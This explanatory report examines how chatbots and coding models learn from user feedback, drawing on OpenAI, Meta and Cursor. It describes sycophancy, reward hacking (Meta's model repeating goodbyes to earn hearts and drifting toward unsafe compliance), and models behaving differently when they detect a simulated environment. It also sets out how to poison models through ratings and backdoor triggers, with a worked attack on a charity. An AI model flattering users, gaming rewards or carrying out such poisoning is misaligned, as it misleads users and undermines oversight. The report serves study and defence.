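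OpenAI said it would change how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The change would help with flattery that people tire of. It would do much less about dependence, because someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort may report being satisfied for months. The company also offered users more control over ChatGPT's personality, saying that one default could not suit 500 million people a week. Letting each person choose a personality, instead of setting it by pooled ratings, keeps one user's taste for praise from affecting everyone else's conversations, but it also lets the people most at risk choose the flattering version.

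GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first model for which OpenAI reported training directly against sycophancy. OpenAI had a grader score responses to conversations resembling real traffic and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the standard model, sycophantic responses fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. If the problem began with GG in late March, the correction took more than four months, compared with five days for the rollback.

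The live results are reassuring because they come from new conversations. However, OpenAI did not say whether it measured sycophancy with the same grader it used in training. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that grader detects while keeping subtler forms, much as the models in the booking simulation learned to talk customers out of a trip once a judge had stopped them from lying about it.

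Many users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a target of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The company had removed user approval from one part of the process, but it came back as a business goal. Whatever reward a developer chooses, someone has to decide how much popularity to give up for a less flattering model.

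That decision matters most for a small share of users. OpenAI's analysis of a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 percent. Such small shares of users barely affect an average rating. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added tests for emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent.

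OpenAI has also found ways to use people's interactions with a model without rewarding the model for pleasing them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent, de-identified conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically checked the new replies for disallowed content. This tested the new model in realistic situations and did not use people's approval to judge its replies.

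OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August 2026 update, describes one set of test questions drawn from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. A grading model with web access checked the answers, and the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than its predecessor. User flags affect only which questions are in the test, so a user who flags a true statement out of annoyance adds a useless question but doesn't teach the model to repeat a falsehood.

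The same report describes a new disagreement between offline and live tests. In long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad responses, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy on self-harm in 90.1 percent of its messages, significantly below its predecessor's 96.7 percent. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model while it investigated the discrepancy. These trials measured how the model behaved, whereas the April 2025 trial measured whether people liked it. OpenAI therefore had a better reason this time to set an offline result aside, but it again let favourable live results outweigh a specific warning.

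That report has separate tests for emotional reliance but no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI promised more reliable facts and more focused answers in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and the Japanese version of the announcement adds that the model will offer a correction when mere agreement would not help. Without a published sycophancy score, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement OpenAI measured in GPT-5 has lasted through later updates.

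OpenAI still uses user feedback to continuously train one part of the system, GPT-5's router. This program decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer a message. Its training signals include when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The router doesn't write responses, so it can't flatter users directly, but it could learn to send them to whichever model they find more agreeable.

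### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of training that OpenAI had used, varying only the strength of the feedback reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. Because people give hearts on purpose, they belong with explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, though the paper calls them an implicit signal. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a small, self-selected group of users supplies nearly all the information.

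The researchers chose hearts partly because they seemed to correlate with lasting satisfaction. New users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5 percent higher. However, 10 percentage points is a very large difference when only 0.1 percent of replies get hearts. The correlation also does not show that a reply written to attract a heart will bring anyone back, because people who like a chatbot will both reward it and return to it.

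The training had three steps:

1. They assembled a million examples from real conversations, each with up to ten turns of history and a label for whether the last reply got a heart. They included enough hearted replies to make up 10 percent of the examples, because a model trained on the natural proportion would have seen very few.
2. They trained a reward model, which they named P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.
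3. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model for that kind of prompt picked the best, and training made it more likely. A penalty kept the model from straying too far from its original behaviour.

A heart applies to a single reply, so unlike a comparison between two answers, it gives the reward model no information about what the same user would have thought of a different reply. To measure how much this matters, the researchers removed one answer from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It predicted people's preferences only about 3 percent less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. This suggests that sparse reactions can be almost as informative as careful comparisons if there are enough of them.

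P[Love] was good at predicting hearts. Given a random reply that had received a heart and a random reply that had not, it would score the hearted one higher about 85 percent of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the scores and changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But none of those ten versions had been trained on hearts. Training a model on the score can push it toward replies that P[Love] overrates, so the correlation may not hold for a model trained that way.

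For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hearts, compared with no reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
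| Unsafe replies to safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the gains are small in absolute terms. A million replies earned about 1,000 hearts without the reward, 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The smaller gain is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many. The larger gain is well beyond what chance would produce.

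Han and colleagues estimated that helpfulness fell by 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. The score comes from another reward model, trained on experts' judgements, and its scale is arbitrary, so users would not necessarily have found the answers 16 percent less useful. Still, people gave more hearts to a model that trained assessors would have rated lower, and the gap widened as the reward's weight increased, so the researchers preferred the lower weight.

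Replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks without getting longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a flattering or dependent relationship is most likely to do harm. People sometimes gave hearts to answers they believed to be correct, but P[Love] was a poor measure of whether answers were true, so the extra hearts are not evidence of better information.

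### Why the model kept saying goodbye

The repeated "bye" is a clear example of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when they thank the chatbot and it says goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The goodbye hadn't caused the heart, but the reward model could only learn that the two went together, and the language model learned to say goodbye more often.

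At the higher weight on hearts, the model said goodbye even when it made no sense. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did so again when they typed more gibberish. In another example, it answered a greeting with a farewell. Goodbyes also became more common at the lower weight, but the researchers saw no such repetition. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

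OpenAI's testers had complained of the opposite, that HH was too eager to keep people talking. Both companies had rewarded approval, but people's habits in giving it differed. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, while daily return, one of the measures that favoured HH, depends on their wanting another conversation. To predict what a model will learn from a feedback signal, developers have to study when people give it as well as what they mean by it.

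The effect on refusals is less visible and potentially more serious. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so P[Love] sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, which pushed the model towards complying. The researchers tried to remove such cases from the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. They then kept the data unfiltered, including messages from hostile users, and relied on the separate safety reward to counter this pressure.

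It was only partly effective. Unsafe replies to test prompts rose from 11.4 percent to about 13 percent with either weight. The increase is modest, but users did not intend to make the model less safe. They caused the increase by withholding hearts when they didn't get what they wanted.

Han and colleagues found it hard to predict what the model would learn from the reward. Researchers write the standard for most rewards themselves, but users had defined this one through millions of choices to click or, far more often, not to. The team discovered the goodbyes by reading conversations. They suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but penalise one in reply to a greeting. They had not tested this, and it would not correct faults that the helpfulness score also misses.

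They also propose using P[Love] as a release gate, which a new version would pass only if it scored at least as well as the current one. The test would be cheap and fast, since it needs only a fixed set of prompts and no live trial. They recommend it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because by itself it mostly rewards a positive tone. Even as one test among several, it could block a correction. A version that flattered less or refused more dangerous requests would probably collect fewer hearts, and the gate would then keep the faulty but more popular version in use.

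## How a few users can change a model for everyone, 2025

The people who gave hearts to cheerful goodbyes weren't trying to change Meta's chatbot, but someone could use the same buttons to change a chatbot on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user with an ordinary account who taught small language models false claims and an insecure coding habit using only prompts and ratings. The false claims appeared mostly in multiple-choice tests, but the coding habit also appeared when a model wrote programs freely.

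### What an ordinary account can do

Most earlier research on poisoned training data assumed an attacker who could write both the question and the answer. A chatbot user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. This looks like strong protection, because a user can reward a falsehood only if the model produces it.

Hillel and colleagues got round the problem with contrived prompts that made the model give the false answer some of the time. The simulated attacker rewarded the false answers and marked down the true ones, and these ratings went into the training data along with everyone else's. Like the trolls who made Tay repeat slurs, this attacker supplies the words, but the aim is to change what the model later tells other people.

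The prompts worked on every model tested. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47 percent of the time, and Zephyr-7B, which sometimes added text of its own, gave it 68 percent of the time. GPT-5, used only for this check, gave it 43 percent of the time.

### Why a contrived answer can carry over

Rewarding a model for stating a falsehood when a contrived prompt asks for it can also make the model more likely to state it to someone who sincerely asks, because training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. An update that makes a sentence more likely after one prompt also makes it somewhat more likely after similar prompts, so the attack worked better when the contrived prompt included the ordinary question. The false answer also has to come up often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because then training can do little to make it more likely.

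Research on inoculation, a training technique, suggests that the carry-over should be limited. Developers who have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour sometimes add an instruction that asks for it. The model may then learn to misbehave only when asked, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Another 2025 paper with the same main title found that traits trained this way rarely appeared by default, but that prompts resembling the original instruction brought them back. Inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). By the same logic, a model trained on an attacker's contrived prompts might learn only how to answer prompts of that kind.

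### What the models learned

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues used KTO, the method Williams and colleagues had used for simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Ten percent of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. Some of the false claims were about an invented animal called a wag, and others were about financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index. The coding habit was to switch off the check that confirms a website is genuine before data is exchanged with it.

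| What the attacker taught | Model chose it from two options | Model produced it in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51–65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5 percent of the time and the false news 34 percent. The lower figure for the animal, 51 percent, is about chance, so that model no longer preferred the true answer but had little preference for the false one. The figure was 65 percent when the contrived prompts included the ordinary question. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the change.

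The model almost never repeated the invented facts in open-ended answers. With 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, it answered as it had before training. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16 percent of answers. When the researchers wrote false answers to ordinary questions into the training data, the model repeated them in 93 percent of open-ended answers. Keeping users from writing the training answers therefore offers considerable protection, at least against invented facts.

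The multiple-choice test may also exaggerate the danger. It offers the model two statements, much as the contrived prompts did, and these could act like the reminders that bring back an inoculated trait. That explanation doesn't fit the insecure code, which appeared in open answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new concept. If so, a realistic attacker would do better to encourage a bad habit the model already has than to teach it about an invented animal.

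The effect was also much weaker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The figure was 11 percent for false choices about the animal and 5 percent for open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results and conclude that the vulnerability is general. The results show that KTO is not the only method at risk, but a drop from at least 51 percent to 11 percent suggests the choice of method matters a great deal.

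Nobody has shown that the attack works on a commercial chatbot. The researchers assembled the feedback logs themselves and trained directly on them, but companies may filter ratings in undisclosed ways and combine them with other rewards. Meta's hearts, for example, affected its chatbot only through a reward model, a setup the experiments did not test.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

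A small number of false ratings can change a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73 percent of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For every model size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers also planted fine-tuning examples that taught a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples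 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of planted examples needed.

This is partly because a model goes through its training data in small batches and adjusts its weights after each one. In the experiment with 10,000 ordinary examples, a batch held 33 examples, so about one batch in three contained a poisoned example. Adding more ordinary examples adds more batches, but the model still trains on every poisoned example.

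Ordinary examples can cancel that effect only if they push the same answer the other way. Suppose each false rating pushes the model one unit towards the falsehood and each honest rating of the same answer pushes it one unit back. Ratings on other subjects hardly affect the answer, so:

net push ≈ false ratings − honest ratings on the same question

Hillel and colleagues explain their result with the hypothesis that even ten thousand people rating recipes and holiday plans would give the model no reason to doubt a claim about wags. This would also explain why a system can cope with a lot of careless feedback and still be open to attack. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) found that learning from people's follow-up messages worked even when many were noisy or irrelevant. Random errors partly cancel because they push the model in different directions, but coordinated errors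 all push it the same way.

The sum is a simplification because each repetition teaches the model less than the last, and unrelated training can weaken what it has learned. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their attacks. An attack that planted only 100 documents in pre-training failed. They studied only behaviours that follow a rare trigger, and nothing in the clean data contradicts those behaviours.

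The share of poisoned data should matter more for broad changes. Weeks and colleagues had to poison about a tenth of conversations before their chatbots often insulted polite strangers, probably because every polite conversation trained them to do the opposite. The share also matters if the developer trains on a fixed number of ratings drawn at random. Drawing one rating in a hundred would leave an attacker with about 2 of their 200, but it would also discard 99 percent of the honest feedback.

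### An attack on a rarely discussed subject

Suppose a chatbot company trains on a million ratings a month, and only 50 of them concern a small charity. These figures are invented. An attacker wants the chatbot to say that the charity is corrupt and aims for 200 poisoned ratings, the number used in the main experiments.

If contrived prompts produce the false answer 47 percent of the time, an attacker would need about 426 conversations to get and reward it 200 times, or roughly seven hours at one minute each. Those 200 ratings would be 0.02 percent of all ratings but 80 percent of those about the charity. On a subject with 20,000 honest ratings, the same 200 would be about 1 percent.

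The company could count only a limited number of ratings from each user. The attacker would then need at least as many accounts as the number of ratings divided by the limit, rounded up. Because 200 examples hardly affected open answers about invented facts, the table also gives the accounts needed for 5,000:

| Ratings counted per user | Accounts for 200 ratings | Accounts for 5,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
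| No limit | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 250 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 5,000 |

One determined person could probably manage 40 accounts, but 1,000 would take money or a crowd. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes one crowd, a Reddit community founded that January, which discussed how to corrupt AI systems and had 46,000 followers by August. The community plants false text on the web, however, and does not target ratings.

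Few people ask about the charity, so a false answer could last for months before anyone complained. User feedback is also valuable on obscure subjects, because a few ratings can change an answer. If the chatbot had picked up a falsehood about the charity by accident, a few dozen people who knew better might be able to correct it. A defence that stops 200 false ratings from changing an answer will often also stop 50 true ones.

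### Limiting each person's influence

The best-developed work on such limits concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from simulations that about a thousand votes could move a leading model up or down the ranking. Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it for software that recognises which model wrote an answer. An attacker who rates a chatbot's own answers would avoid that expense because they already know which model they are using.

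The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena on making attacks more expensive. Requiring a login raises the price of each account, and limiting votes per account means an attacker needs more accounts. Most honest users lose nothing by logging in, but people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. A vote limit has a larger drawback because it also discards honest ratings. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how often honest people vote, for instance on their median number of votes. Suppose ten users give 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 8, 20 and 60 ratings. The median is 2, and counting at most 2 from each user keeps only 17 of the 100 ratings. The company would lose most of what its heaviest users know, though the remaining ratings would represent its users more evenly.

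Per-account limits fail if one person can easily create many accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public system for rating AI agents on three blockchains, where the only safeguard was that owners could not rate their own agents. The paper flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as probably coordinated, based on signs of shared funding. Removing their ratings left many agents with no valid ratings.

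A company could also give more weight to users it trusts. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a similar idea on an agent's stored notes. A small bonus for trusted notes had no measurable effect on the attack, while a larger one shut out genuine evidence, and accuracy fell to 4 percent. The paper recommends a fixed limit on the share of retrieved material that may come from untrusted sources. The test did not change a model's weights, but favoring trusted users' ratings seems likely to create the same difficulty.

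*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with existing methods, one dishonest rater can, in the worst case, ruin the result for everybody by exaggerating a preference on a point that matters to no one else. In theory, a developer could prevent this by designing the training so that honesty is each rater's best strategy, but the paper also proves that any such method can, with ten raters, deliver as little as a tenth of the best possible benefit. A classic theorem about voting implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

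One proposed compromise estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median, so an extreme rater can't move the result far. Under some restrictive assumptions, a rater gains very little by lying. But the method needs many ratings from each person, and most chatbot users rate almost nothing. One part of the guaranteed limit on error is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of ratings each one gives, so if the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many ratings to keep that part from growing.

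*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows, more encouragingly, that in an idealised limit raters gain nothing from manipulation if they can choose only which side to support and not how strongly. A single thumbs-up doesn't indicate strength, but a user can add strength by rating the same falsehood 200 times. This is a good argument for strictly limiting how many ratings each person can give on a subject.

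### Screening prompts and ratings

A person reading the logs would easily spot the contrived prompts that Hillel and colleagues used. A filter for a fixed phrase would miss many of them, because several wordings worked. A language model could read each conversation and discard the rating if the user had supplied the answer, but this would also discard ratings of games, quizzes and role-play. Worse, it would discard some of the most useful feedback, such as a user's approval after the chatbot repeats their correction of a mistake.

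Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and screening results in other studies vary widely. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn during a single conversation. Every attack built up to an openly harmful request, and screening users' messages flagged them all. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the planted examples looked like ordinary training data, as a false claim about a charity probably would, and most of the filters tested found none of them.

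Statistical checks on the ratings can be just as weak. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, detectors that looked for unusual reward scores caught at most 8.6 percent of poisoned comparisons while wrongly flagging 5 percent of clean ones. At those rates, the chatbot company would remove about 17 of the attacker's 200 ratings, along with 50,000 honest ones.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify false ratings. Their method works on pairs of answers, as DPO does:

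1. For each pair, calculate how much training would change if someone had swapped the better answer and the worse one. The amount is the same whether or not the existing label is true.
2. Estimate the largest number of labels an attacker could have swapped.
3. Remove that many pairs, starting with those where a swap would have the largest effect, or give such pairs less weight.

Removing pairs helped most when the attacker had targeted those with the largest effect. The method also discards honest judgements about very different answers, and these judgements may be the most informative. The mathematical guarantee covers a much simpler model than a chatbot. It also weakens where the data contain few comparisons of a given kind, so rarely discussed subjects would get the least protection.

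### Comparing answers before release

A company could also look for the effects of an attack before releasing an update, by asking the old and new versions the same questions and tracing each changed answer to the ratings that caused it. If 200 ratings from a few new accounts had changed what the chatbot says about a charity, a reviewer would have good reason to hold the update back. This check would also catch attacks nobody had anticipated, provided the questions covered the subject.

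Researchers have begun to develop related checks for models that keep learning. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing recent rounds of training with one another, so that a rare but large attack stands out even if earlier attacks have affected the model. This method does better than existing ones in the paper's experiments, but a patient attacker might evade it by spreading the ratings over many rounds. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead calculates how much damage an attacker who adapts during training could do. The paper applies this calculation to a simple reward model for helpfulness, which is far smaller than a chatbot.

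The main drawback of comparing answers is the time it takes, because honest corrections change answers too. If an update changed 2 percent of the answers to 100,000 test questions, reviewers would have 2,000 changes to check, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. To save time, a company could release well-supported changes quickly and hold back those that depend on a few accounts until someone has checked them. Corrections on obscure subjects would then take longest to reach users.

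## Coding models updated every few hours, 2025–2026

Cursor releases new versions of its coding models several times a day, which a company couldn't do if reviewers had to compare answers before every release. These models are the best evidence that frequent updates are worthwhile. Programmers usually find out soon whether suggested code works, and they react to it as part of their job, so Cursor collects a huge number of judgements without asking for ratings.

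Speed matters because a fault goes on affecting people until the company fixes it. Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 of the 400 million requests that Cursor's Tab model handles each day. That makes 40,000 bad results a day, or 3.6 million over a three-month wait for the next model. If Cursor removed the fault with 20 updates at two hours each, there would be at most about 67,000 bad results. The fault and the 20 updates are invented, but the advantage would still be large if the fix took several times as many updates.

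### Teaching Tab when to suggest nothing

Tab guesses a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, it shows the guess, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. Wrong guesses are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model could not know what a person will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

Copilot, a rival assistant from GitHub, once used a separate filter for this. As Jackson and colleagues recount, a programmer found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Below 15 percent, it showed nothing. Cursor trained Tab itself instead, using reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns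 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. The model gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with a better than 25 percent chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on how long a suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

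Cursor released the retrained model on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* points out that dropping the weakest suggestions raises the acceptance rate even if the remaining ones are no better.

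That is probably most of what happened, but it was still an improvement. Suppose users had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, which ZenML considers a reasonable guess. In the same situations, the new model would show 79 suggestions and users would accept 38.4 percent of them, again about 30. (This assumes the 28 percent is a relative increase, which Cursor doesn't specify.) Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49, so Tab would interrupt people much less while giving them about as many useful suggestions as before. How much the fast cycle contributed is less clear, because Cursor did not compare the new model with one trained on the same reactions in a single batch.

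RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open-source software. The team modified a coding plug-in to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab, and a rejection when the user edited something else or did nothing for 10 seconds, even if the user was only distracted. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so it used an AI judge to score the suggestions instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same judge's scores served as the final test, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. The experiment shows that the training method works on a small scale, but not how feedback from real users would change a model.

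### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient method ("policy" is the technical term for a model's way of choosing actions). The model varies its suggestions somewhat at random, and training reinforces whatever earned a high reward. Each suggestion contributes a change to the weights:

change = step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the suggestion)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make a given suggestion more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the suggestion earned a positive reward, and in the opposite direction if the reward was negative. Averaged over enough suggestions, these changes point in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest.

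The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the version being trained. Suppose an old version closed a bracket too early in half of the relevant situations, and an update reduced this to one in 20. Logs from the old version would contain ten times as many early brackets as the new one produces. Training on those logs again would keep penalizing an error the model now rarely makes, and might make it less likely to close brackets even where it should.

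Jackson and colleagues therefore need suggestions from the new model after each update, and they can get them only by releasing it. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The method requires this short cycle, which also benefits users.

Cursor is less strict about this in simulated training, where the model works on practice tasks with no user present. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explained that the weights keep changing while practice sessions are still running, so some of the data is out of date by the time training uses it. He thought this might reduce learning by a few percent but said it was well worth it because no chips sit idle. Cursor keeps its live training on-policy, even though this leaves some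 chips idle. Users' reactions are already noisy, and using out-of-date ones would make it even harder to tell real improvements from chance.

### The five-hour Composer cycle

Composer does bigger jobs than Tab. A programmer describes what they want, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it ends the task. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training before release, first more pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning.

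Most of the reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding environments. These can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. They are not perfect copies of the computer either. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently from how it does in production. Training on real use avoids both problems. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor does it:

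1. **Signals.** The current version of Composer works for users while software in the editor records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. **Reward.** Cursor's programs convert the responses into reward signals. The company has not published the formula, and Cassano would not discuss it.
3. **Weight update.** Training calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights in light of the rewards, then applies the changes.
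4. **Tests.** The new version goes through a set of automated tests, including CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark of real software engineering tasks. These tests serve as the release gate, and a significant decline should stop the update.
5. **Release.** If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one behind Auto, the setting with which users let Cursor choose a model for them. The next cycle then begins with their responses to it.

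The whole process takes about five hours, which leaves no time for the days of hands-on trials that OpenAI's staff gave GPT-4o. Cursor has to rely on automated tests to catch nearly everything, about 34 times a week. If each update independently had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the probability of at least one such fault in a week would be 29 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single weekly update. With such frequent updates, Cursor could also replace a bad version within hours, provided somebody noticed the fault.

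The tests also have to cover more than coding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that any update could erode a model's safety training. CursorBench is the only test Jackson and colleagues name, and a benchmark of engineering tasks would not show whether Composer had become more willing to write malicious software.

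Live training only works on a model that is already good enough for people to use. Cassano called this the paradox of the method, because people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Simulation is also more efficient. A simulated task can be run 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the good attempts with the bad ones, whereas a real user provides a single attempt. A strange result in simulation wastes some computing time, but with a real user it spoils their work. Dzhulgakov described live training to Sequoia Capital as the cherry on top, and Cassano hoped that it would one day be a big cherry.

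### What the live tests measured

Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the version in use before Composer 2:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. If 100 in every 1,000 conversations included a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 97 would afterwards. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error, though a company with Cursor's traffic can measure differences of this size. They also don't say how many updates produced the changes. The tests are therefore good evidence that live training helps, but only weak evidence of how fast it corrects any particular fault.

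These measures are better than most because a programmer who keeps a bad edit has to work with it afterwards, and so has a reason to delete it. GPT-4o passed its A/B test in 2025 because people enjoyed its flattery, and they had no similar reason to reject it. Keeping an edit still isn't proof of quality, because people also keep code they haven't read closely.

Larger gains have come from slower training. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 61.7 percent with Composer 2 to 69.3 percent with its successor, Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's product page, *Composer*. This gain isn't directly comparable with the results of the five-hour updates. Cursor still releases named versions and is now training a much larger model from scratch, which suggests that five-hour updates aren't enough.

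### How often other developers update

In 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid raters, and released a new model only every few months. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, fits that description. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that the company previewed one model in March 2026 and launched the next on 8 July, after training it with reinforcement learning.

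*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) reported a score 11 percent above the previous model's on a coding benchmark. The same training had made the model overthink and check its own work excessively. This keeps users waiting, but a benchmark that counts solved tasks doesn't penalise it, so a developer without live feedback can miss the problem. Cognition noticed it without live training, so fast updating isn't the only way to find such faults, but impatient users would have signalled it immediately.

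GitHub uses reinforcement learning for Copilot's next-edit suggestions, but the reward comes from a grader its engineers designed. GitHub chose reinforcement learning partly because examples of good edits can't teach a model what makes an edit bad. A designed grader is predictable and doesn't expose anyone to half-trained models, but it can only penalise what its designers thought of.

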